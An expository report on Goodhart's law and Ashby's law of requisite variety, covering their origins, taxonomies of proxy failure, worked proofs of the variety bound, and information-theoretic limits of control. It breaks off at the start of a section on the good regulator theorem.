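# Goodhart's law and Ashby's law of requisite variety as constraints on optimising systems

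## The two laws and the question of their status

Goodhart's law and Ashby's law of requisite variety are claims about the limits of control. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is in its popular form the claim that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody uses the measure as a target. Ashby's law, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, is the claim that a regulator can cancel disturbances only as far as its range of responses allows. Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy and Ashby's out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Both have since spread to management and public policy, and Goodhart's law has also spread to work on artificial intelligence.

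Schools are the usual example of Goodhart's law. Suppose schools with higher test scores mostly teach better, so a ministry starts to judge schools by their scores. Teachers now have a reason to drill pupils on past papers, and scores can rise without much change in what pupils understand. Radix UK's *Big data*, which draws on an interview with Goodhart, attributes rising exam results to teaching to the test. Kay notes in *Grade inflation*, however, that when results rise it is hard to tell whether students have improved or standards have fallen.

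A thermostat set to 20 °C illustrates Ashby's law. On an ordinary winter night the boiler switches on and off, and the room stays at 20. In a severe cold spell the boiler runs without a break and the room still cools to 16. The sensor works and the setting is right, but the heating system has no response that matches this weather.

### What Goodhart and Strathern wrote

Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, just after central banks' monetary targets had lost their link with national income. He proposed that any regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody leans on it as a means of control. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" and explained that he had based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

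Most people now quote a different sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Her sentence and Goodhart's make different claims, although Goodhart counts hers as a restatement of his own.

Goodhart's sentence is about the relation between two quantities, such as the stock of money and national income. He predicts that the relation will break down when somebody manipulates one quantity to change the other. The official figure for the stock of money can still be accurate when this happens. Strathern's sentence is about how well a single quantity works as a measure. Her example was the British upper-second-class degree, or "2.1", which distinguishes less between students as it becomes the expected result. A measure can also become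 less useful while the old statistical relation holds. If every school drills its pupils equally and every score rises by ten points, the better schools still score highest, and scores correlate with good teaching as closely as before, but the ten-point rise no longer shows that pupils have learned more.

Neither sentence implies that the goal itself suffers. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe two tests on which the same students tend to do well. Teaching general test-taking skill will probably weaken the correlation between the scores, but the students may be no worse off.

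As a claim about every regularity, Goodhart's 1975 wording is false. *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), a blog post, gives hand-washing as the counterexample: populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and governments have acted on that regularity through rules for food workers and lessons in schools. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) defends a narrower reading, in which the law covers regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In his example, sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably be disappointed, since couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

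Soap removes germs whatever the government's policy is, whereas the link between rings and births depends on customs, which people can change. Goodhart's own longer explanation, which Steele quotes, fits this reading: relationships estimated from the past depended on the policy the authorities were then pursuing, so they are not guaranteed to hold under another policy. This claim is considerably weaker than a prediction that the relationships will collapse, and much easier to defend.

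### Ashby's law and the terms it needs

Ashby's law applies when, for each response by the regulator, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The number of distinct outcomes then cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proves this by counting entries in a table and summarises it in the slogan "variety can destroy variety".

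A regulator, in this sense, is a system that chooses responses to keep outcomes within a wanted set despite disturbances. A disturbance, written D, is an event that affects the outcome but is not chosen by the regulator. Ashby's first example is a heated water bath. The wanted set is a temperature between 36 and 37 °C, and the disturbances include cold draughts and cold objects placed in the water. Insulation would also help, but it absorbs disturbances passively, without choosing a response, which is called buffering.

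The house in winter can supply numbers. Suppose that there are four kinds of day, that each step colder takes 3 degrees off the room, and that each step of heating adds 3 degrees. The room temperature in °C is then:

| Day | Heating off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Cool | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Cold | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Freezing | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

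With all four settings, the heating can hold the room at 20 every day. With only "off" and "medium", it can do no better than two different temperatures, for instance 20 on mild and cold days and 17 on cool and freezing ones. This is Ashby's limit: four disturbances divided by two responses gives two outcomes. Having enough settings does not guarantee success, because the heater may be too weak. If its four settings add only 0, 1, 2 and 3 degrees, the room reaches just 14 on a freezing day.

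Variety is the number of distinguishable states a thing has, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, expressed in bits. The four kinds of day have a variety of 4, or 2 bits, and a pack of 52 playing cards, in Ashby's example, has 5.7 bits. The count depends on the observer. Ashby describes a semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions, giving 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36.

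Entropy, the average uncertainty in bits of a random quantity, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state. When the four kinds of day are equally likely, entropy equals log-variety, 2 bits. If half of all days are mild, a quarter cool, an eighth cold and an eighth freezing, log-variety is still 2 bits but entropy falls to 1.75, because a guess of "mild" is now right half the time.

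Mutual information is how many bits we learn about one quantity by observing another. For the day D and the heater setting R, it is I(D;R) = H(D) − H(D|R), where H(D|R) is the average uncertainty about the day that remains once we know the setting. Suppose again that the four kinds of day are equally likely and that the heater has two settings, off on mild and cool days and medium on cold and freezing ones. A person who sees the setting can rule out two of the four kinds of day, so I(D;R) is 1 bit. The room temperature, 20 or 17, also provides 1 bit about the day. With all four settings in use, the setting provides 2 bits about the day and the room temperature provides none. Ashby suggests judging regulators in this way. For example, a buyer who tests two water baths should take the one whose temperature record contains no information about the disturbances it met.

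### Goals, proxies and four ways they come apart

Goodhart's law involves an optimiser, a true goal and a proxy. An optimiser is a process that picks, from the options open to it, one that scores highest on some objective. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation in roughly this way, as scoring each option in a space with a function and choosing one with a high score. The true goal, V, is what the designer or principal wants. The proxy, U, is the measurable stand-in that the optimiser optimises.

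Suppose a head teacher wants pupils to understand mathematics and compares three timetables by the average test score, U, that each would produce. The ordinary timetable would score 60, extra lessons 66 and a year of past papers 74, so the head teacher picks the past papers. A perfect measure of understanding, V, would give the same timetables 60, 65 and 55, so the timetable with the best proxy score is the worst of the three for the true goal. A head teacher who had never thought of the past papers would have picked the extra lessons and served the pupils better. Optimisation pressure is how far a search raises the proxy, and one way to measure it is by the number of options compared.

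Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, so the top-scoring school has probably been lucky as well as good.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where the relationship that held under ordinary conditions no longer holds.
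- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, breaks the link.

The mechanisms often occur together, and which label fits can depend on whose goal is at stake. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher alters pupils' marks. The effect is causal if the teacher uses the marks to track learning, but adversarial if a ministry uses them and the teacher has other aims. (They call the party that acts on the proxy the "regulator", but Ashby uses that word differently, so this report calls that party the optimiser.) They also concede that nobody had formally set out Goodhart's law or its relatives, and that their categories do not match what the original writers discussed. Their list is best read as a classification of what now goes under Goodhart's name, not as an analysis of what he meant in 1975.

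### Theorem, regularity or analogy

People cite both laws with the same confidence, and calling both "laws" obscures how much their status differs. In this report, a claim counts as a theorem if it follows from stated assumptions, an empirical regularity if someone has to check those assumptions case by case, and an analogy if no one has specified what each variable corresponds to.

By this test Goodhart's 1975 sentence is an empirical regularity. On Steele's reading, the relevant check is whether the relationship depends on behaviour that the new policy will change. Some of the claims now made under Goodhart's name follow from their assumptions alone. For example, if a score is the sum of the true goal and an independent random error that averages zero, then the options scoring above any cut-off will on average have scores that overstate their true value. Evidence from a real school is still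 needed to establish whether the errors in its test scores are independent of what its pupils understand.

Ashby insists that his law is a theorem. He writes that it "owes nothing to experiment" because it concerns the ways in which entries can sit in a table, and he compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. Experiments can only supply the tables. A few pages later he applies the law to a dictator, concluding that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to one man-power and no more, and adds that the future must test whether this is true. The two remarks are consistent, because applying a theorem to the world requires a test even if the theorem itself does not. But he calls the claim "exact and uncompromising", which seems too generous, because he does not list the disturbances, the responses open to Hitler or the outcomes that would count as control.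 The claim is therefore still an analogy, though it could become something stronger if someone counted these.

### Fixed objectives and fixed behaviour

A fixed-objective design is a system that is given an objective before it starts operating and does not revise it in response to what happens afterwards. One example is a thermostat that its owner sets to 20 °C and never touches again. Its behaviour changes all day, but its objective stays the same. Ashby makes the same point with a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The beam swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, while the angle between beam and aircraft stays at zero. He also allows for a separate controller who sets the target and can change it, as a household does when it turns the thermostat's dial, and the regulator then holds whatever target it receives.

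Ashby's law limits a system's behaviour. A heater with one setting fails in changeable weather, and it would still fail if its owner revised the target every hour. The law does not determine whether the target is a good one, and Ashby states that throughout his book he assumes that outside considerations have already fixed the goal. An argument from requisite variety to the failure of fixed objectives therefore needs a further premise, for example that fixing the objective also narrows the system's responses.

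Goodhart's law bears on the objective more directly, because an objective that someone can write down in advance is often a proxy. If there is a lamp under a wall thermostat, the thermostat can hold its own reading at 20 °C while the far side of the room sits at 16 °C, and a heater with more settings would not help.

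## Ashby's law as a counting theorem

Ashby's law assumes that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Ashby introduces this assumption in chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where he describes a game before returning to regulation.

### The game between D and R

Two players, D and R, have a table in front of them. D moves first and chooses a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where row and column cross is the outcome. R is trying to get a particular letter. Ashby's first table is very kind to R:

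| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can get *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and can get *b* or *c* just as reliably. The second table, with five rows and four columns, is more mixed. R can find each outcome in these columns:

| Row | Columns with *a* | Columns with *b* | Columns with *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ, δ | α | β |
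| 2 | α, γ | none | β, δ |
| 3 | β, γ, δ | none | α |
| 4 | γ | β, δ | α |
| 5 | β | γ | α, δ |

Here R can still force either *a* or *d*, because every row contains both. R cannot always get *b*, which is missing from rows 2 and 3, and can never get *c*, which does not occur. Column γ gives *a* in the first four rows, so if D never plays 5, R can get *a* by playing γ every time, without looking at D's move.

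One of Ashby's exercises has the same feature. A butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for three possible guests.

Ashby points out that little can be said about tables in general, since anyone can fill them in as they like, so he keeps only those in which no column contains the same outcome twice. This rules out the second table and the butler's cellar. In the remaining tables, whenever D changes row, R has to change column to keep the outcome the same. Ashby places no restriction on how one column relates to another.

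A disturbance can have several components, and each combination of them gets its own row. A cyclist has to cope with traffic and gusts of wind at the same time, so five traffic situations and four kinds of gust make 20 rows. If the machinery that produces the outcome is erratic, for instance because the mains voltage fluctuates, Ashby counts the fluctuation as part of the disturbance too.

### The proof and how tight the bound is

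Suppose a table has r rows and c columns, and R has chosen which column to play in answer to each row. Let m be the number of different outcomes this strategy produces. Each outcome appears at most once in any column, so R can use one column for at most m rows. With c columns, R can answer at most m × c rows. R has to answer all r rows, so m × c ≥ r, and m ≥ r/c.

Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives the usual form of the law:

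V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties, in bits, of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. (The brackets distinguish them from V, the true goal.)

Arithmetic supplies an example. Let the disturbances be the numbers 0 to 8, and let R respond by adding 0, 1 or 2. If R always adds the same number, nine disturbances give nine different sums, so the premise holds. The bound is 9/3, or three outcomes, and R can reach it:

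| Disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R adds | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3.170 and the responses 1.585, which leaves 1.585 for the outcomes.

The bound limits the number of outcomes, but R's goal is usually to reach particular ones. In this game, {2, 5, 8} is the only set of three outcomes that R can achieve. If the target is exactly 4, R succeeds only against disturbances 2, 3 and 4.

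R may also be unable to reach the bound at all. Ashby illustrates the theorem with a table of nine disturbances, which run across the top in this version, and three responses:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R plays α | f | k | m | b | c | h | j | a | l |
| R plays β | f | e | k | b | q | h | d | p | n |
| R plays γ | k | f | a | b | c | m | d | j | h |

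The bound is again three outcomes, but the fewest R can achieve here is five. R can get *k* against disturbances 1 to 3, *h* against 6 and 9, and *j* against 7 and 8. Disturbances 4 and 5 each need an outcome of their own, because no other disturbance can lead to any of their letters. Ashby knows that such gaps can arise, and he wants only the least variety possible in the most favourable case.

Having enough responses is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also stress in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022). In one of their examples, two rooms each have a thermostat. Each room may or may not need heat, whatever the other needs, so there are four possible situations, but two thermostats that always switch together have only two settings. They also point out that counting states ignores scale. An army of ants may have more fine-grained complexity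 than its surroundings and still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate. Their generalised law requires a system to have at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale.

A designer who can accept w different outcomes can use the theorem to work out that R needs at least r/w responses. If the thermometer in Ashby's water bath reads to a tenth of a degree, 11 readings from 36 to 37 °C are acceptable. If the disturbances would produce 33 different readings with the heater at any fixed setting, the heater needs at least 33/11 = 3 settings.

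### Resets and buffering

Suppose R has a fourth response in the arithmetic game, called "reset", which makes the outcome 5 whatever the disturbance. R can hold the outcome at 5 by playing it every time. If the theorem applied, nine disturbances and four responses would leave at least three outcomes, and a player who always used the same response would be left with nine. The theorem does not apply because it assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, and the reset column contains 5 nine times.

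*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) calls a controller that always responds in the same way "useless". That is true only when different disturbances need different responses. Restarting a computer clears many software faults, even if the person restarting it doesn't know which one occurred. A circuit breaker likewise deals with many kinds of overload by cutting the current.

Ashby extends the theorem to tables where a column repeats its outcomes. If each outcome appears k times in a column, R can use that column for up to k × m rows, and the law becomes

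V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k

Suppose that in the arithmetic game insulation makes disturbances 0, 1 and 2 all act like 0, 3, 4 and 5 act like 1, and 6, 7 and 8 act like 2. Then k is 3 and the bound falls to a single outcome. R can reach it with the same three responses as before, adding 2, 1 or 0 respectively to get 2 every time.

A tortoise's shell acts as a buffer, reducing all sorts of blows and bites to a slight disturbance. Ashby contrasts the tortoise with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each attack as it comes. His law in its original form applies to the fencer's case.

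Later writers replaced log₂ k with a general term K, the number of bits that buffering removes. In the game with the reset, K is zero when R adds a number and 3.170 bits when R resets, so a single constant cannot describe it. If an analyst sets K to whatever makes up the difference between the two sides of the inequality, no observation could conflict with the law. The analyst therefore has to measure K separately, for example by holding the response fixed, varying the disturbance and recording how much the outcome changes.

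### The law in terms of entropy

Counting treats a disturbance that happens every day like one that happens once a century. Ashby therefore gives a second version that uses entropy, and its proof fits on one line:

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The first step holds because learning the response cannot, on average, make us more uncertain about the outcome. The second follows from the premise that, once we know the response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The equality holds because H(D) + H(R|D) and H(R) + H(D|R) both measure our uncertainty about the disturbance and the response together. None of these steps depends on what causes what.

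The term H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains when we know the disturbance. Ashby notes that the lower limit on H(E) is lowest when this term is zero, which means that the disturbance fully determines the response. Heylighen and Joslyn make more of it in Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a page in an online reference work on cybernetics. They credit Arvid Aulin with extending the law to cover ignorance, and with buffering included they write it as

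H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

They read H(R|D) = 0 as complete knowledge and H(R|D) = H(R) as complete ignorance. Ashby's 1956 derivation already included H(R|D), so the extension is mainly one of interpretation.

The arithmetic game, without reset or insulation, shows what the term does. Suppose the nine disturbances are equally likely:

| How R chooses | H(R) | H(R given D) | Lower limit on H(E) | Actual H(E) |
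|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.170 | 3.170 |
| Aims for 2, 5 or 8 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Picks at random | 1.585 | 1.585 | 3.170 | 3.374 |
| Swaps "add 0" and "add 2" | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 3.170 |

A player who picks at random does worse than one who does nothing, because the outcomes now spread from 0 to 10.

The last row is a problem for the phrase "complete knowledge". This player follows the successful strategy but adds 0 where it should add 2, and 2 where it should add 0. Its response still depends strictly on the disturbance, but all nine outcomes are different. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a thermostat that maps "temperature too low" to "heat". If it were miswired to heat only when the room was warm enough, H(R|D) would still be zero, because the term measures whether the response is predictable from the disturbance, not whether it is correct.

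They also list more varied action and less ignorance as two separate ways to reduce the variety of outcomes. Only the difference H(R) − H(R|D) enters the formula, however, and this is the mutual information I(D;R). The law can therefore be written as

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K

Giving a regulator a hundred more responses does not improve regulation if it picks among them at random, because H(R) and H(R|D) rise by the same amount. The responses have to carry information about the disturbance.

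### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby links his law to theorem 10 of Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, briefly in the 1956 book and again in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted by Springer in 1991). By his account, he noticed the connection after finding the law.

Shannon's theorem concerns a message sent over a noisy line. An observer who sees both what went in and what came out sends corrections to the receiver along a second channel. The corrections cannot remove more noise than the second channel's capacity. If the line flips one binary digit in a hundred at random, the observer needs about 0.08 bits of correction for every digit sent.

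In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance and the correction channel is the regulator. The message is the constant value that the regulator is meant to maintain, and its entropy is zero because it never varies. One can then measure a regulator's capacity in bits per second or per day and compare it with the rate at which disturbances arrive.

One of his exercises does this for a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers supply the general's intelligence. Each sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter, so together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million that the enemy can generate. The general can dictate 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so complete regulation would be impossible even with perfect intelligence. The calculation assumes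 that every distinguishable manoeuvre needs its own reply. If one well-placed minefield stops thousands of them, the general needs far fewer bits.

Ashby's law limits how far a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes, but unlike Shannon's theorem it does not guarantee that the limit can be reached. Shannon proved that a correction channel with enough capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, if the observer codes the corrections well. This relies on the freedom to design the code, while Ashby's regulator R has to work with a fixed table of outcomes. In his table of nine disturbances, R has enough responses for the law to allow three outcomes, but it cannot get below five. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, calls the law a restatement of Shannon's theorem, and *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* describes it as a generalisation, but both descriptions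 omit this difference.

### The popular form and the bacterium

People often quote the law in a stronger form, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica's dictionary entry *Law of Requisite Variety* comes close to this, requiring the regulator's variety to equal or exceed that of the system it regulates. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, claiming that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances.

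In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, another entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, Heylighen and Joslyn write that the popular form of the law "does not hold in general" because it ignores buffering. Their example is a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements, yet it copes with an environment that contains many kinds of danger and opportunity.

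They are right about the popular form. The reset is enough to refute it, and the popular form can fail even without buffering. In the arithmetic game, three responses can handle all nine disturbances if 2, 5 and 8 are all acceptable outcomes. The popular form is correct only when the premise holds and only one outcome is acceptable.

The bacterium's bearing on Ashby's law is less clear. Heylighen and Joslyn say it succeeds because variety can decrease spontaneously, so that blind movement is normally enough to bring it to a favourable place. If so, the same behaviour leads to the same outcome in many different situations, and Ashby's premise fails. They take this to contradict his claim that only variety can destroy variety, which is indeed too strong as a general statement. But Ashby allows that the environment sometimes blocks enough variety for an organism to survive without changing its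 response, and his extended theorem covers that case.

Two things besides buffering could also explain the bacterium's success. First, it may face fewer relevant disturbances than it seems to. If all that matters is whether conditions are getting better or worse, there are two disturbances and two responses, which satisfies even the popular form of the law. Second, it acts many times. Choosing between two actions 20 times in a row can produce more than a million different sequences, and Ashby's framework allows a response to have many parts. Heylighen and Joslyn do not specify the disturbances, the outcomes or the period, so we cannot tell how much of the bacterium's success is due to buffering.

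Their practical advice is also doubtful. They recommend always trying to maximise a system's internal variety, because the system can face an unlimited variety of perturbations. But under their own inequality, buffering is an alternative, and it may take fewer resources. They also observe in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* that the more actions a system has, the harder it is to select the right one.

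### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991) makes the most sweeping criticism in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling requisite variety "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. He accepts it as one strategy among others, suited to certain control problems.

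Ashby concedes that the law is "trite in the simple cases". His example is a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in exposure and distance. The camera obviously needs at least twenty settings to make every negative equally dense and sharp. He thinks the law becomes useful in large systems, where intuition is no longer reliable.

Calling the law a tautology is a weak objection by itself, because every theorem's conclusion is already implied by its premises. Pythagoras' theorem is still useful to surveyors. Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory" but still thinks its consequences are profound. No phenomenon can contradict a theorem, so Dewhurst can only point to systems that do not meet the law's premise. Whether a particular system meets it is an empirical question.

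His point about design is stronger. An engineer who believes the popular form of the law and has three responses for nine disturbances will try to build six more responses. Insulation, a reset or a wider tolerance might solve the problem for less.

Applying the law also requires care in counting the disturbances. Ryan treats two disturbances as the same if one response can counter both, and he remarks that this way of counting "does a lot of the work" in the law and has to be valid in any real application. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam count in a similar way. In the arithmetic game, with 2, 5 and 8 acceptable, adding 2 counters disturbances 0, 3 and 6, so Ryan would count three disturbances where Ashby counts nine. Both methods correctly show that R needs three responses. Ashby divides nine disturbances by three acceptable outcomes, while Ryan has three disturbances and treats success as a single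 outcome. Combining Ashby's nine disturbances with Ryan's single outcome would wrongly suggest that R needs nine responses.

The same choice arises when somebody tests the premise on a real system by holding the response fixed, varying the disturbance and checking whether the outcomes differ. A water bath measured to a thousandth of a degree will almost certainly satisfy the premise, since no two draughts cool it by exactly the same amount, but then the wanted range contains about a thousand distinct outcomes and the law requires little of the heater. If the only outcomes are "in range" and "out of range", the owner wants to keep the outcome constant. But at any fixed setting, at least two of three different draughts must then produce the same outcome, so the premise fails.

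## What a regulator must sense and model

The entropy form of Ashby's law has a separate term for buffering, which must be measured case by case. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) prove a similar bound that replaces this term with a more definite one, the most that a regulator could achieve without sensing anything.

### Blind and sighted regulators

A blind regulator, which engineers call open-loop, acts without any information about the present state of the system, like a timer that turns the heating on at six every morning. A sighted regulator, which they call closed-loop or feedback, lets its action depend on a measurement. Let X be the state of the system before the action, X′ the state afterwards, and C the regulator's own state, which determines what it does. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is

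H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

where B is the largest cut in entropy that a blind regulator could make with the same actions. One bit of sensing is therefore worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

A switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 has an entropy H(X) of 1 bit. If the only actions are "leave" and "flip", a blind regulator removes no entropy, because the switch is still equally likely to be in either position afterwards. A regulator that can see the switch leaves a 0 alone and flips a 1, so the switch always ends at 0. It uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, the most the bound allows. With a third action, "reset to 0", a blind regulator can remove the whole bit by resetting every time, so sensing has no advantage.

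A sensor that misreads the switch one time in ten provides 0.53 bits of information. If the regulator can only "leave" or "flip" the switch, the switch then ends at 0 nine times in ten. This leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the regulator has again removed as many bits as it sensed.

The proof uses the fact that a sighted regulator, once it has its reading, is in the position of a blind one facing a narrower range of states, so it can cut entropy by at most B. Averaging over all readings gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Without the reading, uncertainty about the result is at least as great, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). The bound follows because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C).

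The 2000 paper is vague about B. In a longer treatment, Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define it as the largest cut from any starting distribution, not only from the actual one. An example shows why this matters. A ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the regulator has two actions:

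| Ball starts in box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action α moves it to | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Action β moves it to | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A blind regulator can remove only half a bit, since either action leaves the ball in box 1 half the time and in boxes 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each. A regulator that knows whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two has one bit of information and can bring the ball to box 1 every time. It removes 2 bits, which is more than 0.5 + 1. The bound still holds because B is 1, since a blind regulator could remove a whole bit by choosing α if the ball were known to start in box 1 or 2.

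If no response brings two disturbances to the same outcome, as Ashby assumed, B is zero and the bound reduces to his law without buffering. Unlike the buffering term, B does not depend on the regulator's strategy, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the result. But a single reset can make the bound useless. In the arithmetic game with nine disturbances and a reset, B is 3.17 bits, which is all the initial uncertainty, so the bound places no limit on any regulator, even one that never uses the reset.

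A regulator can also waste the information it senses by correcting too much. Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature and the error of its thermometer both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The thermometer then provides half a bit of information about the room's deviation. If the regulator corrects by the full reading, the new deviation is the thermometer's error with its sign reversed, so the standard deviation is still 1 degree. If it corrects by half the reading, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 degrees. Touchette and Lloyd show that a correction of this kind, scaled to the reliability of the sensor, removes all the entropy that the bound allows.

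*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) distinguishes regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to the causes of those errors. A cow's brain contains a centre that generates more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. The cow also has temperature sensors in its skin. When ice-cold air blows past, its nervous system responds to the cold air, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. A regulator that responds only to errors can never hold the outcome perfectly constant, because it does nothing until there is an error.

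### Systems that are unstable by themselves

Some systems make small deviations grow. A pencil balanced on its tip falls faster the further it leans, so a regulator that keeps it upright constantly needs new information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate for linear systems. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved versions of it in the early 2000s.

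In a linear system, each time step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues, written λ, are the factors by which deviations grow or shrink in different directions. To stabilise the system, the regulator has to receive more than

Σ log₂ |λ| bits per step,

where the sum covers the eigenvalues whose size is at least 1. A system with a single eigenvalue of 4 therefore needs more than 2 bits a step.

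To see why, suppose the deviation lies somewhere between −1 and 1, a range of width 2, and quadruples at every step unless the regulator corrects it. The sensor divides the range into equal parts and reports which part contains the deviation. The regulator then aims its correction at the middle of that part:

| Bits per step | Parts | Width of each part | Width after the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
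| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 |

With one bit the range doubles each step, and with three it halves. Two bits hold it steady if nothing else disturbs the system, but any further noise, however slight, accumulates from step to step, so the regulator needs more than two. Directions in which deviations die out by themselves need no bits, so a system with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

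The calculation assumes that the regulator can apply a correction of any size. A heater that is too weak will fail at any data rate.

The same arithmetic applies to chaotic systems. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action stretches small uncertainties by a factor of at least 2^λ per step (λ is an exponent here, not an eigenvalue), the regulator needs at least λ bits per step to hold the system in place. In one of their later simulations, a feedback rule held a chaotic sequence close to a chosen value for 100 steps, and the sequence began to wander again as soon as they switched the rule off.

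The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information rate needed to stabilise a system, but not the rate needed for greater precision, and it gives no useful bound for a system that is already stable. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that covers both cases. Information must flow from the system to the regulator at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if the regulator were switched off. The derivation assumes that the system's uncontrolled behaviour depends only on its present state, that the regulator's push adds to the system's own motion, and that the regulated system has settled into a steady statistical pattern.

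Their simplest case is a bit that flips at random, on average once per unit of time, while a regulator tries to keep it at 0. If p is the share of time the bit spends at 0, the regulator needs at least (2p − 1) log₂(p/(1 − p)) bits per unit of time:

| Share of time at 0 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum bits per unit of time | 0 | 0.49 | 2.54 | 6.50 |

The information the regulator needs grows without limit as p, the share of time the bit is kept at 0, approaches 100%. The regulator that needs the least information corrects wrong bits but also flips some correct bits to 1. To keep the bit at 0 for 70% of the time, it flips correct bits at three-sevenths of the natural rate. Its actions are then statistically the same as the random flips reversed in time. A regulator that only corrected wrong bits would need more information for the same result.

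Leighton and colleagues also apply the bound to bacteria, which bears on the earlier question of how a bacterium with two actions copes with a varied environment. They cite estimates that bacteria use about a hundredth of a bit of information per second to climb towards food, so bacteria do regulate by sensing but need very little information. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims straight and then tumbles in a random direction, which is markedly worse than the theoretical best. Some other species occasionally reverse direction instead. At very low information rates, no strategy does better than reversing if the cell can sense only how fast conditions are improving or getting worse.

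The bound is least useful when the regulator is meant to spread the system more widely than it would spread by itself. The bound's minimum can then be negative, and Leighton and colleagues give a case where the best regulator needs no information.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator can have information about a system without having a model of it. Conant and Ashby claim in their paper's title that every good regulator also needs a model, and they offer a proof in the paper.

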